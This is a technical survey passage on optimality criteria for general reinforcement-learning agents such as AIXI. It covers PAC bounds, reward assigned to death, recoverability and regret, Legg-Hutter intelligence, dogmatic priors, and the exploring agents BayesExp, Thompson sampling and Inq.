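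$$\sum_{t\ge 1}\mathbb{1}\!\left[V^{*}(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}(s_t)>\varepsilon\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent is following then, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as roughly the number of mistakes that the agent makes.

An algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if with high probability this count stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the logarithm of one over the allowed probability of failure. A gap goes to zero exactly when, for every $\varepsilon$, it exceeds $\varepsilon$ on only finitely many steps. The strong definition therefore requires the number of bad steps to be finite, and a PAC guarantee limits how large that number can be.

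Kakade proved such a guarantee for every finite Markov decision process. For a fixed accuracy and horizon, the bound on the number of bad steps grows in proportion to the number of transition probabilities, ignoring logarithmic factors. A process with 10 states and 5 actions has 500 transition probabilities. The bound does not depend on how long the algorithm runs.

Kearns and Singh's earlier guarantee of this type required ergodicity. Kakade could drop that assumption because the states $s_t$ in the formula are the ones the algorithm itself reaches. Kakade calls the definition "somewhat self-referential" and remarks that the algorithm acts near-optimally only from "those states it happens to visit".

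The agent that stops on step 1 makes exactly one bad step for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. Kakade's algorithm does hardly any better in the same environment. It treats a state as unknown until it has tried every action there a set number of times, and in an unknown state it takes the action it has tried least. The only actions here are "wait" and "stop", so it must take "stop" by step 2 and makes at most two bad steps, well within the bound. Lattimore and Hutter also had PAC algorithms in mind when they wrote their 2011 caveat.

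Idling does at least raise the count, so an agent that idles for a billion steps has a count of about a billion. It can still be PAC, because a polynomial plus a billion is a polynomial, but the explicit bound will include the billion.

Majeed, citing Kakade, raises the same objection as Plaut and colleagues against all standards that apply with probability 1 along the agent's own histories, and gives it as one reason theorists usually assume ergodicity.

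That diagnosis is only partly right, because requiring the gap to vanish along all histories would not exclude the agent that stops, as we saw. To exclude it, the standard must cover the empty history, where every agent starts. Majeed also defines a stricter set of policies, whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$ after every history, including the empty one, and this set excludes the agent that stops. But for $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, no policy belongs to the set in both heaven-and-hell environments. Majeed considers the condition too strict for an agent that has to learn, since it may need to act badly at first to find out which environment it is in.

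### What a reward of 0 after death assumes

Anyone who calls the self-ending agent useless assumes that 0 is the right score for the time after its end. The formula for value adds up rewards over an endless future, so it requires a number for that time, even though a destroyed agent receives no reward, not even a reward of 0.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compared two ways of modelling death. In the first, death is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it receives the same observation and reward forever. In the second, the agent dies when the environment stops sending observations and rewards. The probabilities of all the possible next observations and rewards add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that nothing arrives. If nothing arrives, the interaction ends, because a policy needs a complete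 history to choose an action. AIXI's prior includes such environments because it ranges over programs, some of which stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all.

Martin and colleagues proved that the two models give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. The value formula multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, so missing probability adds nothing to the total, just as a reward of 0 would. An agent that models death as the end of all input therefore implicitly assigns it a value of 0.

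Adding a constant to all rewards can therefore change what an agent does. Normally it doesn't, because the values of all policies shift together, but here the value of silence stays at 0. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 0.8 per step and stopping brings silence. An agent that knows this will wait, since 0.8 is more than 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, waiting gives −0.2 per step, silence is still worth 0, and the same agent stops at the first opportunity.

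Martin and colleagues showed more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. They suggest that this could serve as a tripwire, making an agent end itself once it becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous. Designers who do not want this effect can model death as a state and set its reward explicitly. In the example, a death reward of −1 would restore the preference for waiting.

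The reward assigned to death determines how much the agent loses by ending itself on the first step, but not whether it passes the test. If waiting gives a reward of 1 per step and death gives $c \le 1$, the agent's regret after $m$ steps is $m(1-c)$, which is zero when $c = 1$. For every $c$, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value is zero from step 2 onwards, because all policies receive the same reward once the agent is dead.

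A heavy penalty for death would therefore not repair the definition. If death gives a reward of −1,000 per step and life gives between 0 and 1, then rescaling all rewards to the range from 0 to 1 puts every living reward above 0.999 and death at 0. An agent that knows about the penalty will go to great lengths to avoid death, but an agent that ends itself on the first step is still strongly asymptotically optimal. The rescaling also shrinks the differences in reward between ways of living to less than a thousandth of the scale, so an agent that survives can waste its whole life and fall short of the optimal value by what looks like a tiny amount.

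Modelling death as silence also affects what an agent can learn about death. Suppose an environment kills the agent with probability 1 per cent at every step, whatever it does, and the agent initially considers this environment and an otherwise identical safe one equally likely. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the deadly version by 0.99, so after 500 steps it considers the safe version about 150 times more likely. The agent had less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long, but if it had died, it could not have updated its beliefs.

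Martin and colleagues proved that this happens to AIXI in general. They write that AIXI learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Its estimate of the probability of death on the course it follows goes to zero, whatever the true probability is. It may still believe that actions it never takes would be deadly, so it need not conclude that "stop" is harmless.

Missing probability may not represent death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that it tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They find it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance, since a program that stops producing output has only stopped making predictions. They also show that the standard value function can be derived from the ignorance interpretation, so the formula does not determine which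 interpretation is correct.

The interpretation can still change what an agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward. If rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. But if the missing half of the probability is only a failure to predict, the agent might reasonably ignore it and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Action 2 would then have a value of 2, and the agent would choose it every time.

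## 2015 and 2016: measures that count reward from the first step

The self-ending agent passes any test that measures only future performance from the agent's own history, whatever reward a designer assigns to death. A measure must count reward from the first step to fail this agent. Regret does this, as does the value of a policy at the empty history, averaged over environments according to a prior. Both have known weaknesses, since no agent can keep its regret sublinear in both heaven-and-hell environments, and the average depends on the prior's weights. Papers from 2015 and 2016 show how serious these weaknesses are.

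### Recoverable environments

Leike and colleagues studied the environments in which an agent that eventually becomes optimal also has low regret. They used a condition called recoverability, under which past mistakes have a shrinking effect on the value the agent can still obtain.

Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$ of the true environment $\mu$ for the first $t-1$ steps, while another follows some other policy $\pi$, however bad. From step $t$ onwards both act perfectly. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible difference between their prospects goes to zero:

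$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)\right]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Both terms contain the optimal value $V^*_\mu$, so the difference measures only how the earlier actions have changed the agent's position. In an ordinary bandit, this difference is zero at every step.

In the environment with the actions "wait" and "stop", the optimal policy always waits, and the optimal value stays at 1 along its history. A policy that stops on the first step reaches histories from which the optimal value is 0. The difference between the two optimal values is therefore 1 at every step from the second onwards, which is the largest possible because values lie between 0 and 1. In the three-lever machine, the difference is smaller, at $2/3-1/10$, or about 0.57, at every later step.

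### How the theorem works

Leike and colleagues proved that if $\mu$ is recoverable, the discount function is well behaved, and $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in mean, then $R_m(\pi,\mu)/m$ goes to zero. The theorem also covers strongly asymptotically optimal agents, because strong asymptotic optimality implies asymptotic optimality in mean.

The proof compares the agent with the rival $\pi'$ that collects the most reward in the first $m$ steps. At a late step $t$, with $\mu$ left out of the notation,

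$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}\!\left[V^{\pi'}(h_t)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}\!\left[V^{*}(h_t)\right]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^{*}(h_t)\right]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[V^{\pi}(h_t)\right].$$

The inequality holds because no policy has a value above the optimal one. The first approximation follows from recoverability, which means that the optimal value from the rival's position is nearly the same as from the agent's. The second follows from asymptotic optimality in mean. So for any $\varepsilon$ there is a step $t_0$ after which the rival's expected value exceeds the agent's by less than $\varepsilon$. The best rival may change with $m$, but the same $t_0$ works for all rivals because the recoverability condition covers every policy. For the agent that stops, the first approximation fails, because the optimal value is 1 from the rival's position and 0 from the agent's.

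What remains is to get from discounted value to regret, which has no discounting. Let $d_k$ be the rival's expected reward at step $k$ minus the agent's. The chain limits the weighted average of $d_k$ over every window of time that starts at or after $t_0$, while regret is the plain sum of $d_k$ up to step $m$. The proof adds up the windows, counting each one as often as necessary to give every step from $t_0$ to $m$ the same total weight. With geometric discounting at $\gamma=0.9$, the first window counts ten times and each later one once. Leike and colleagues adapted this argument from Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006). If $H$ is the effective horizon at step $m$ and $n$ is the number of steps from $t_0$ to $m$, the result is

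$$R_m(\pi,\mu)\;\le\; t_0+n\varepsilon+\frac{H\,(1+\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The first term allows for the loss of all reward before $t_0$, and the second for a small loss at each step after that. The third is needed because the windows extend beyond step $m$, where the rival may do worse than the agent. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $t_0=10{,}000$. After a million steps the terms are 10,000, about 9,900 and about 45, so the regret is at most 2 per cent of the time elapsed. Over more steps, the first and third terms become negligible relative to the time elapsed, and the bound falls towards 1 per cent of it. A smaller $\varepsilon$, with a later $t_0$, can bring that percentage arbitrarily close to zero.

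The theorem does not specify how large $t_0$ is, so it gives no rate of learning. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), a shorter account of the same results, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues concede that an optimal agent "can be arbitrarily lazy", like the one that idles for a billion steps.

The theorem also does not rule out the agent that always stops first and then starts learning from scratch. That agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, so by the theorem it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment. It loses everything only in environments where stopping is fatal, which the theorem does not cover.

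### What the discount function has to do

The theorem requires a discount function whose weights are all positive and never increase, and whose effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

Without the first property, an agent can ignore some steps. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent that gives no weight to even-numbered steps can pull the bad arm on all of them and have a gap of zero, while its regret grows by half a unit per step on average. A similar problem arises if the weights of the even steps are positive but shrink towards zero relative to those of their neighbours, which is why the weights may not go up and down. In the proof, an increase in the weights would give some window a negative coefficient, so an upper bound on that window's average would not help.

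The third property keeps the last term of the bound small. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon that covers all but 1 per cent of the weight is $99m$ steps at step $m$, so the bound exceeds $m$ and is uninformative. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent with such a horizon may keep using a constant fraction of it for exploration, each time adding regret proportional to its regret so far. This warning seems to describe single runs better than averages, because an agent that is optimal in mean must start such explorations with a probability that goes to zero.

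The failure is clearer when the horizon grows faster than the agent's age. For example, the weights could be $1/(k(\ln k)^2)$ from step 2 onwards, and an agent could pull the bad arm from step $T$ to step $2T$ for $T=100$, 10,000, 100 million and so on, squaring $T$ each time. The share of the remaining weight that it loses is about $\ln 2/\ln 2T$, which goes to zero, so the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. But at the end of each bad stretch, it has lost at least half the reward it could have had by then.

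### Why geometric discounting makes recovery hard

Geometric discounting has all three properties, but it makes recoverability very demanding. For example, an agent could start in a poor room that gives a reward of 1/2 per step, with a passage to a rich room that gives 1 per step. The passage gives no reward and takes ten steps to cross in either direction, so there is no trap. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying has a value of 0.5 and crossing has a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the optimal policy stays in the poor room forever.

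An agent that knows the environment and stays put has a gap of zero at every step. After 1,000 steps it has collected a reward of 500, while a rival that crossed at once has collected 990. The first agent's regret is therefore 490, and it keeps growing. The environment is not recoverable, because the optimal value is 1/2 where the optimal policy leads and 1 where the rival's policy leads.

Shortening the passage to one step makes crossing worthwhile but does not make the environment recoverable. An agent in the poor room then has an optimal value of 0.9 instead of 1, even if it arrives there at step 1,000,000. With a bounded horizon, a fixed delay always reduces value by the same share, so a recoverable environment would have to allow recovery to get faster over time. Low regret does not require this. With the one-step passage, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean ends up spending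 nearly all its time in the rich room, although the theorem does not cover this case.

A growing horizon removes the difficulty. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights $\gamma_k=e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$. The horizon that covers all but 1 per cent of the weight is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step 1,000,000, so it grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the number of steps already taken. With the ten-step passage, the optimal policy under these weights waits until step 61 and then crosses, and its regret never exceeds 30. Crossing at step 10,000 would lose about 5 per cent of the remaining value, and crossing at step 1,000,000 about 0.5 per cent.

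More generally, if the horizon grows without limit, any weakly communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent only partly observes the state. Recoverability requires only that a good policy can get back from a mistake, while ergodicity in Leike's sense requires every policy to do so.

### Low regret without asymptotic optimality

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike and colleagues' counterexample is the familiar agent that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the arms always give rewards of 0 and 1, the agent loses 10 units of reward in the first 1,000 steps and only 20 in the first million. But under geometric discounting it is only weakly asymptotically optimal, because its gap keeps returning to at least $1-\gamma$.

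The failure comes from the bounded horizon, under which one bad pull loses the same share of value at any step. With the growing horizon above, a bad pull at step $t$ loses about $1/(2\sqrt t)$ of the remaining value, and the same agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. Replacing each bad pull with $\sqrt t$ consecutive bad pulls restores the counterexample. The gap then keeps returning to about 0.39, while the total regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt m$.

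An agent that loses 20 units in a million steps seems to have little wrong with it, so asymptotic optimality is too strict in this respect. It is also too lenient about an agent that ends itself on the first step.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Regret judges an agent in one environment at a time. Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), instead combined an agent's results in all environments into a single number. They wanted to measure "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and called the result universal intelligence. In the notation used here, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

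$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the empty history. The weight $w(\nu)$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on some chosen reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.

Legg and Hutter considered only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which let them sum rewards without discounting. They avoided discounting because any fixed discount rate limits how far ahead an agent looks, and some task always requires looking further. Later papers use the discounted value from the first step, as in the formula.

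They also had a reason not to score agents by their eventual results. Dealing with a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions until one works. They thought intelligence had more to do with how quickly an agent adapts.

A Bayes-optimal agent with the prior $w$ maximises this score, so AIXI has the highest score if it uses the same prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under that prior, though other agents can get more reward in some environments.

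A fatal first action can now lower an agent's score. In the environment where stopping is fatal, an agent that stops gets 0 instead of 1, which lowers its score by $w(\nu)$. But the class also contains a twin environment in which the effects of the first "stop" and the first "wait" are swapped. If the prior gave both environments in every such pair equal weight, the best achievable score would be the same whichever action the agent took first. Stopping lowers the score only to the extent that the prior assigns stopping a higher probability of being fatal than waiting.

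Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent may walk into a trap. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, but anyone who answers "Yes" in the thirteenth round is shot. After twelve rounds, "Yes" is the intelligent answer, and a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may survive by luck. An agent that dies in this game can still score very highly, because the environment is unusual and has little weight.

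Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far the prior can determine a policy's score. They put 0.999 of the weight on one environment, in which action $\alpha$ on the first step leads to heaven and action $\beta$ leads to hell, and spread the remaining 0.001 over all other environments. Any policy that starts with $\alpha$ scores above 0.999, and any policy that starts with $\beta$ scores below 0.001. An agent that takes $\alpha$ and then does nothing useful therefore outscores an excellent learner that starts with $\beta$. No deterministic policy scores in between, though Leike points out that policies that randomise their first action can. Swapping the two actions in the heavily weighted environment reverses the ranking.

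The same device works against AIXI. Given the first action a version of AIXI takes, one can put nearly all the weight on an environment where that action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. That version's score is then close to 0, and the best possible score is close to 1.

### The dogmatic prior

A bad prior can do more harm when an agent uses it to choose actions than when it is used to score the agent. For almost any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow that policy. They call it the dogmatic prior because the agent obeys an arbitrary "ideology" for fear that deviating would lead to hell, where reward is zero forever.

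The construction starts with a mixture $\xi$, the average of all computable environments under some unobjectionable prior, and a computable policy $\pi$ that the agent is to follow. A new environment behaves like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives this new environment weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and gives $\xi$ weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

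While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, so Bayes' rule never shifts any belief from one to the other. If the agent continues to obey, it expects the value $V^\pi_\xi(h_t)$. If it deviates, it expects 0 from the punishing environment and at most 1 from $\xi$, which makes at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ altogether. Obeying is therefore the only optimal action as long as

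$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)>\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent deviates only when it expects almost nothing from obeying. If it expects 0.3 from obeying, it will not deviate even if the value of deviating is nearly 1 under its ordinary beliefs, because weighting reduces that value to less than 0.01.

In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion of the result on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that an agent with the prior described in the original post would quickly learn that it was not in hell. The reader offered a better example, an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid" for a very long time. In this example, hell gives an obedient agent exactly the same observations and rewards as the ordinary world, so the agent never learns that it is not in hell.

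If the policy gets every third bit right in a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit, the agent can stay forever on any arm with a positive average reward.

The policy can also be to stop on the first step and then do nothing. Before the first action, this policy has positive expected value because $\xi$ includes environments that reward any behaviour, so with a small enough $\varepsilon$ the Bayes-optimal agent will stop on its first step. If stopping is in fact fatal, the agent has ended itself while maximising expected reward under its beliefs. Bayes optimality under an arbitrary prior therefore does not rule out the useless agent either.

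Leike and Hutter conclude that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum under another prior, and that any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some prior.

Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural, because a small change of reference computer can produce them. Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of computer mattered little, since changing it alters the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. This argument works for prediction, where the change adds only a bounded number of errors, but it fails for action, where a single mistake may be irreversible. Ten bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000, which is enough to create a dogma. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. To run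 programs written for the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs mainly a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

Requiring short translations between machines only raises the question of which machine to start from. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily other machines simulate them. The attempt failed because the distribution meant to rank the machines does not exist.

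*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, but those that need 100 or fewer determine almost the whole score.

### An objective criterion or a chosen prior

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This measure counts reward from the first step and needs no prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which makes the measure useless there. Wherever another policy first departs from a given one, some environment gives reward 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after the other's. The agent that ends itself is therefore Pareto optimal too.

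| Criterion | Counts a fatal first step | Depends on a prior | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic optimality | No | No | Ignores any finite period of bad behaviour |
| Sublinear regret | Yes | No | No agent achieves it in every environment with traps |
| Pareto optimality | Yes | No | Every policy has it |
| Legg-Hutter intelligence | Yes | Yes | A different prior can reverse the ranking |

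The dogmatic prior is a strong argument against treating the Legg-Hutter score as objective, but a weaker one against using a prior at all. An agent that faces two unknown actions, one of them possibly fatal, has no observations to guide it, so any reason to prefer one must come from its prior beliefs. Asymptotic optimality needs no such beliefs because it does not score that choice. A measure that does score it requires either defending a prior or assuming that the environment is recoverable.

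Where mistakes are reversible, however, the objective criterion has an advantage, because an asymptotically optimal agent has to find out when the harm it expects would not occur, which a dogmatic agent may never do. Meulemans and colleagues point to the usual remedy of adding exploration to the Bayesian agent, for instance by Thompson sampling.

Exploration can reduce reward at first. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a bandit is known to give a reward slightly below 1, and exactly one of many other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. Suppose the known arm gives 0.99 and there are 1,000 others, all equally likely to be the best. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known arm, and in the first 1,000 steps it loses 10 units compared with always pulling the best arm. An agent that tries the others one by one needs about 500 attempts to find the best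 arm and loses about 500 units, but loses nothing after that. It catches up after about 50,000 steps, and by step 1,000,000 it is about 9,500 units ahead.

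## 2019 to 2026: agents that find the optimal policy in the limit

Cohen and colleagues required only that an agent identify, in the limit, the optimal policy from its current position. Even this is difficult across all computable environments, because any action may become rewarding at any later step. The agent has to keep checking its options while sacrificing less and less reward to do so.

### Why a deterministic policy cannot succeed

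In Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof, an agent can go up, for a reward of 1/2, or down, for a reward of 0. The best policy always goes up, so the value of a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must approach 1/2. If the agent is about to go down throughout the shortest run of steps that carries more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, its value is at most 3/8, so after some step $T$ it never does this again. With $\gamma=0.9$, the run is three steps long and carries 27 per cent of the weight.

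A second environment is identical until step $T$. From then on, going down still gives 0 until the agent completes a whole stretch, and then gives 1 permanently. The agent never completes one, so it receives the same rewards as before and its value stays at or below 1/2. A policy that always goes down loses at most a quarter of the remaining weight and then collects 1 at every step, so its value is at least 3/4. The gap is therefore at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ onwards. With $\gamma=0.9$, the better policy has value 0.81, so the gap is at least 0.31. The second environment is computable if the discount function is, because a program needs only the number $T$ and the lengths of the stretches.

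The argument depends on $T$ being a fixed number. A deterministic policy produces only one history in the first environment, so its last long stretch comes at a definite step. A policy that chooses at random may have no last stretch. For example, an agent could go down with probability $1/\sqrt[3]{t}$ at step $t$. That probability is 1 per cent at step 1,000,000 and keeps falling towards zero, so the gap in the first environment also goes to zero. But the chance of three downs in a row is about $1/t$, which sums to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many stretches and will discover the improvement. If it went down with probability $1/t$ instead, it would still go down infinitely often but would complete only finitely many stretches, because $1/t^3$ has a finite sum.

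Leike concludes that, in general, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, this much exploration prevents any deterministic policy from being even weakly asymptotically optimal. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, which uses the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, going "down" gives a reward of 1/4, and the improvement requires going down from some step $t$ to step $2t$. If an agent does this infinitely often, its average gap from the optimal value repeatedly returns to at least 1/64. If it eventually stops, it misses an improvement that would raise its value by at least 1/8.

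### Why a computable policy cannot succeed

If a program computes an agent's actions, another program can run that program and reward any action the agent does not take. Lattimore and Hutter build such an environment, in which the agent gets 0 at every step and any policy that always acts differently gets 1. The gap stays at 1 forever, so the agent fails both the weak and strong definitions of asymptotic optimality. The argument does not apply to an incomputable policy, because the environment built against it would not be computable either.

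Cohen and colleagues state that a simple modification extends the result to policies that randomise, but they do not spell it out. In one version, the environment estimates the agent's action probabilities to within 1 per cent and rewards only the action with the lower estimate. With two actions, the agent then gets a reward at most 51 per cent of the time, so its gap never falls below 0.49.

This matters less in practice than in theory. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the hostile environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and that the world does not generally appear to be adversarial. They see a greater problem when the environment contains another learner, since the two could try to outdo each other in complexity without limit. The obstacle disappears in smaller classes of environments, and Inq is computable when the class is finite. But no computer can exactly run an agent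 that succeeds in all computable environments.

### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

The simplest agents that meet a weaker definition explore in bursts. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it begins a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. In the first million steps it spends fewer than 100 steps in bursts on average, but the bursts keep occurring and eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it finishes every burst it begins, and its value drops each time.

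BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, replaces the random bursts with phases in which the agent seeks as much information as possible about its environment. Between these phases, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy. According to Leike and colleagues, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in stochastic environments too, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again, so it has no separate exploration phases. If an environment keeps a positive share of the agent's beliefs, the agent keeps a positive chance of drawing it and following its optimal policy, so the agent's predictions about that policy become accurate. Eventually, nearly all of the agent's belief is in environments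 that it cannot tell apart from the true one by acting in this way, and a policy that is optimal in one of them is nearly optimal in the true one. Leike and colleagues used this to prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, however fast the horizon grows.

They also showed why it is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, action $\beta$ gives 1/2 per step in the home state. Taking $\alpha$ twice in a row sends the agent on a detour that gives nothing, unless a path to a better state opens at some step $k$. However often the agent fails to find this path, the path may still open later. So with probability 1, the agent infinitely often draws an environment in which the path opens later and tries the detour.

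In the true environment the path never opens. After the first $\alpha$, the best thing to do is to turn back, which costs one step without reward and has a value of $\gamma/2$. But the agent has committed itself to the environment it drew, so it takes $\alpha$ again. This costs another step without reward and leaves it with a value of at most $\gamma^2/2$. The gap at that moment is at least

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma^2}{2},$$

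which is 0.045 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.125 for $\gamma=0.5$. The detours become rarer, so the expected gap goes to zero, but the gap itself returns to this size infinitely often.

The commitment causes the failure. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step would fix it, given strong assumptions about the discount function. In 2016 they still listed it as an open question whether any randomised policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal.

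### Inq: exploration in proportion to what remains to be learned

Cohen and colleagues answered the question in 2019 with an agent called Inq. On most steps Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it sometimes explores instead, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. It never commits to finishing an exploratory plan it has started.

Inq measures learning by the change in its beliefs. If $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$, then the information gain from a further stretch of history $h'$ is

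$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h_t)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid h_t h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid h_t h')}{w(\nu\mid h_t)} .$$

The information gain is zero if the agent's beliefs stay the same, and large if they shift to environments that had little weight before. In the two-lever machine from the discussion of Bayes-optimal agents, the agent assigns a probability of 0.01 to lever B being better, and a single pull of B reveals whether it is. The gain is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, if B is better and about 0.01 if it is not, so the expected gain is about 0.056.

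Some facts take more than one action to discover, so Inq also considers longer expeditions. An expedition of $m$ steps is a plan that gives an action for everything that might happen over those steps. For each length $m$, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain, which we can call $G_m(h_t)$. At every step it considers the best expedition of each length that starts now, as well as those that started $k$ steps ago and have not yet run their course. It takes the next action of each of these with probability

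$$p_{m,k}(h_t)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,G_m(h_{t-k})\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it explores.

The cap on the left stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. An expedition of $m$ steps has $m$ possible starting points, so expeditions of length $m$ have a combined probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these limits sum to 1 over all lengths. The cap for each expedition is 1/2 for one step, 1/12 for two and 1/36 for three.

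Inq can complete an $m$-step expedition by choosing it $m$ separate times, once at each step. For a three-step expedition, the chance of that is at most $1/36^3$, or about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues admit that this may look inefficient. But if Inq had to finish every long expedition it began, its value would plummet infinitely often, as Thompson sampling's does.

On the two-lever machine with $\eta=1$, one-step expeditions alone give Inq a 5.6 per cent chance of pulling lever B at each step, so it learns what B does within about 18 steps on average. After that there is nothing left to learn, and it acts optimally forever. If B might still improve later, the expected information gain never reaches zero, so Inq always has some chance of exploring again.

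### Why the value of Inq converges

The proof starts from the fact that the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Its total expected information gain, over its whole life, is at most the entropy of its prior,

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)} .$$

To make this sum finite, Cohen and colleagues let the weights of complex environments shrink slightly faster than in AIXI's usual prior.

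At any step, Inq carries out the whole of the best $m$-step expedition with a probability of at least $p^m$, where $p$ stands for $p_{m,0}(h_t)$. Its expected information gain over those steps is therefore at least $p^m G_m$. Since $p$ is never more than $\eta G_m$, this is at least $p^{m+1}/\eta$. Adding up these amounts, and allowing for the weight $w(\mu)$ that the prior gives to the true environment $\mu$, leads to

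$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} p_{m,0}(h_t)^{m+1}\right]\;\le\;\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} .$$

If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite expectation, the sum is finite with probability 1, so its terms go to zero. Therefore $p$ goes to zero for every length $m$. The cap is a fixed positive number, so $p$ can go to zero only if the expected information gain $G_m$ does too.

This step works because Inq's exploration depends on the expected information gain. If Inq explored on a fixed schedule, say with probability $1/\log t$, the argument would bound only the sum of $G_m/(\log t)^m$. The gain could then keep returning to a high level, though less and less often, and a strong guarantee does not allow that.

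The total probability of exploring also has to go to zero. There are infinitely many expedition lengths, but those of 200 steps or more have a total probability of at most 1/200. Only finitely many shorter lengths remain, and the probability of each goes to zero. The same argument works with any number in place of 200.

Inq's predictions then become accurate for every plan of a fixed length, including plans it never follows. If the most informative $m$-step plan has almost no expected information gain, every other $m$-step plan has almost none either. A plan's expected gain is a weighted average, over the environments Inq considers possible, of how far each environment's predictions for that plan differ from Inq's. The true environment is one of them, and with probability 1 its weight stays above some positive number. So if the average goes to zero, the error in Inq's predictions about the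 true environment does too.

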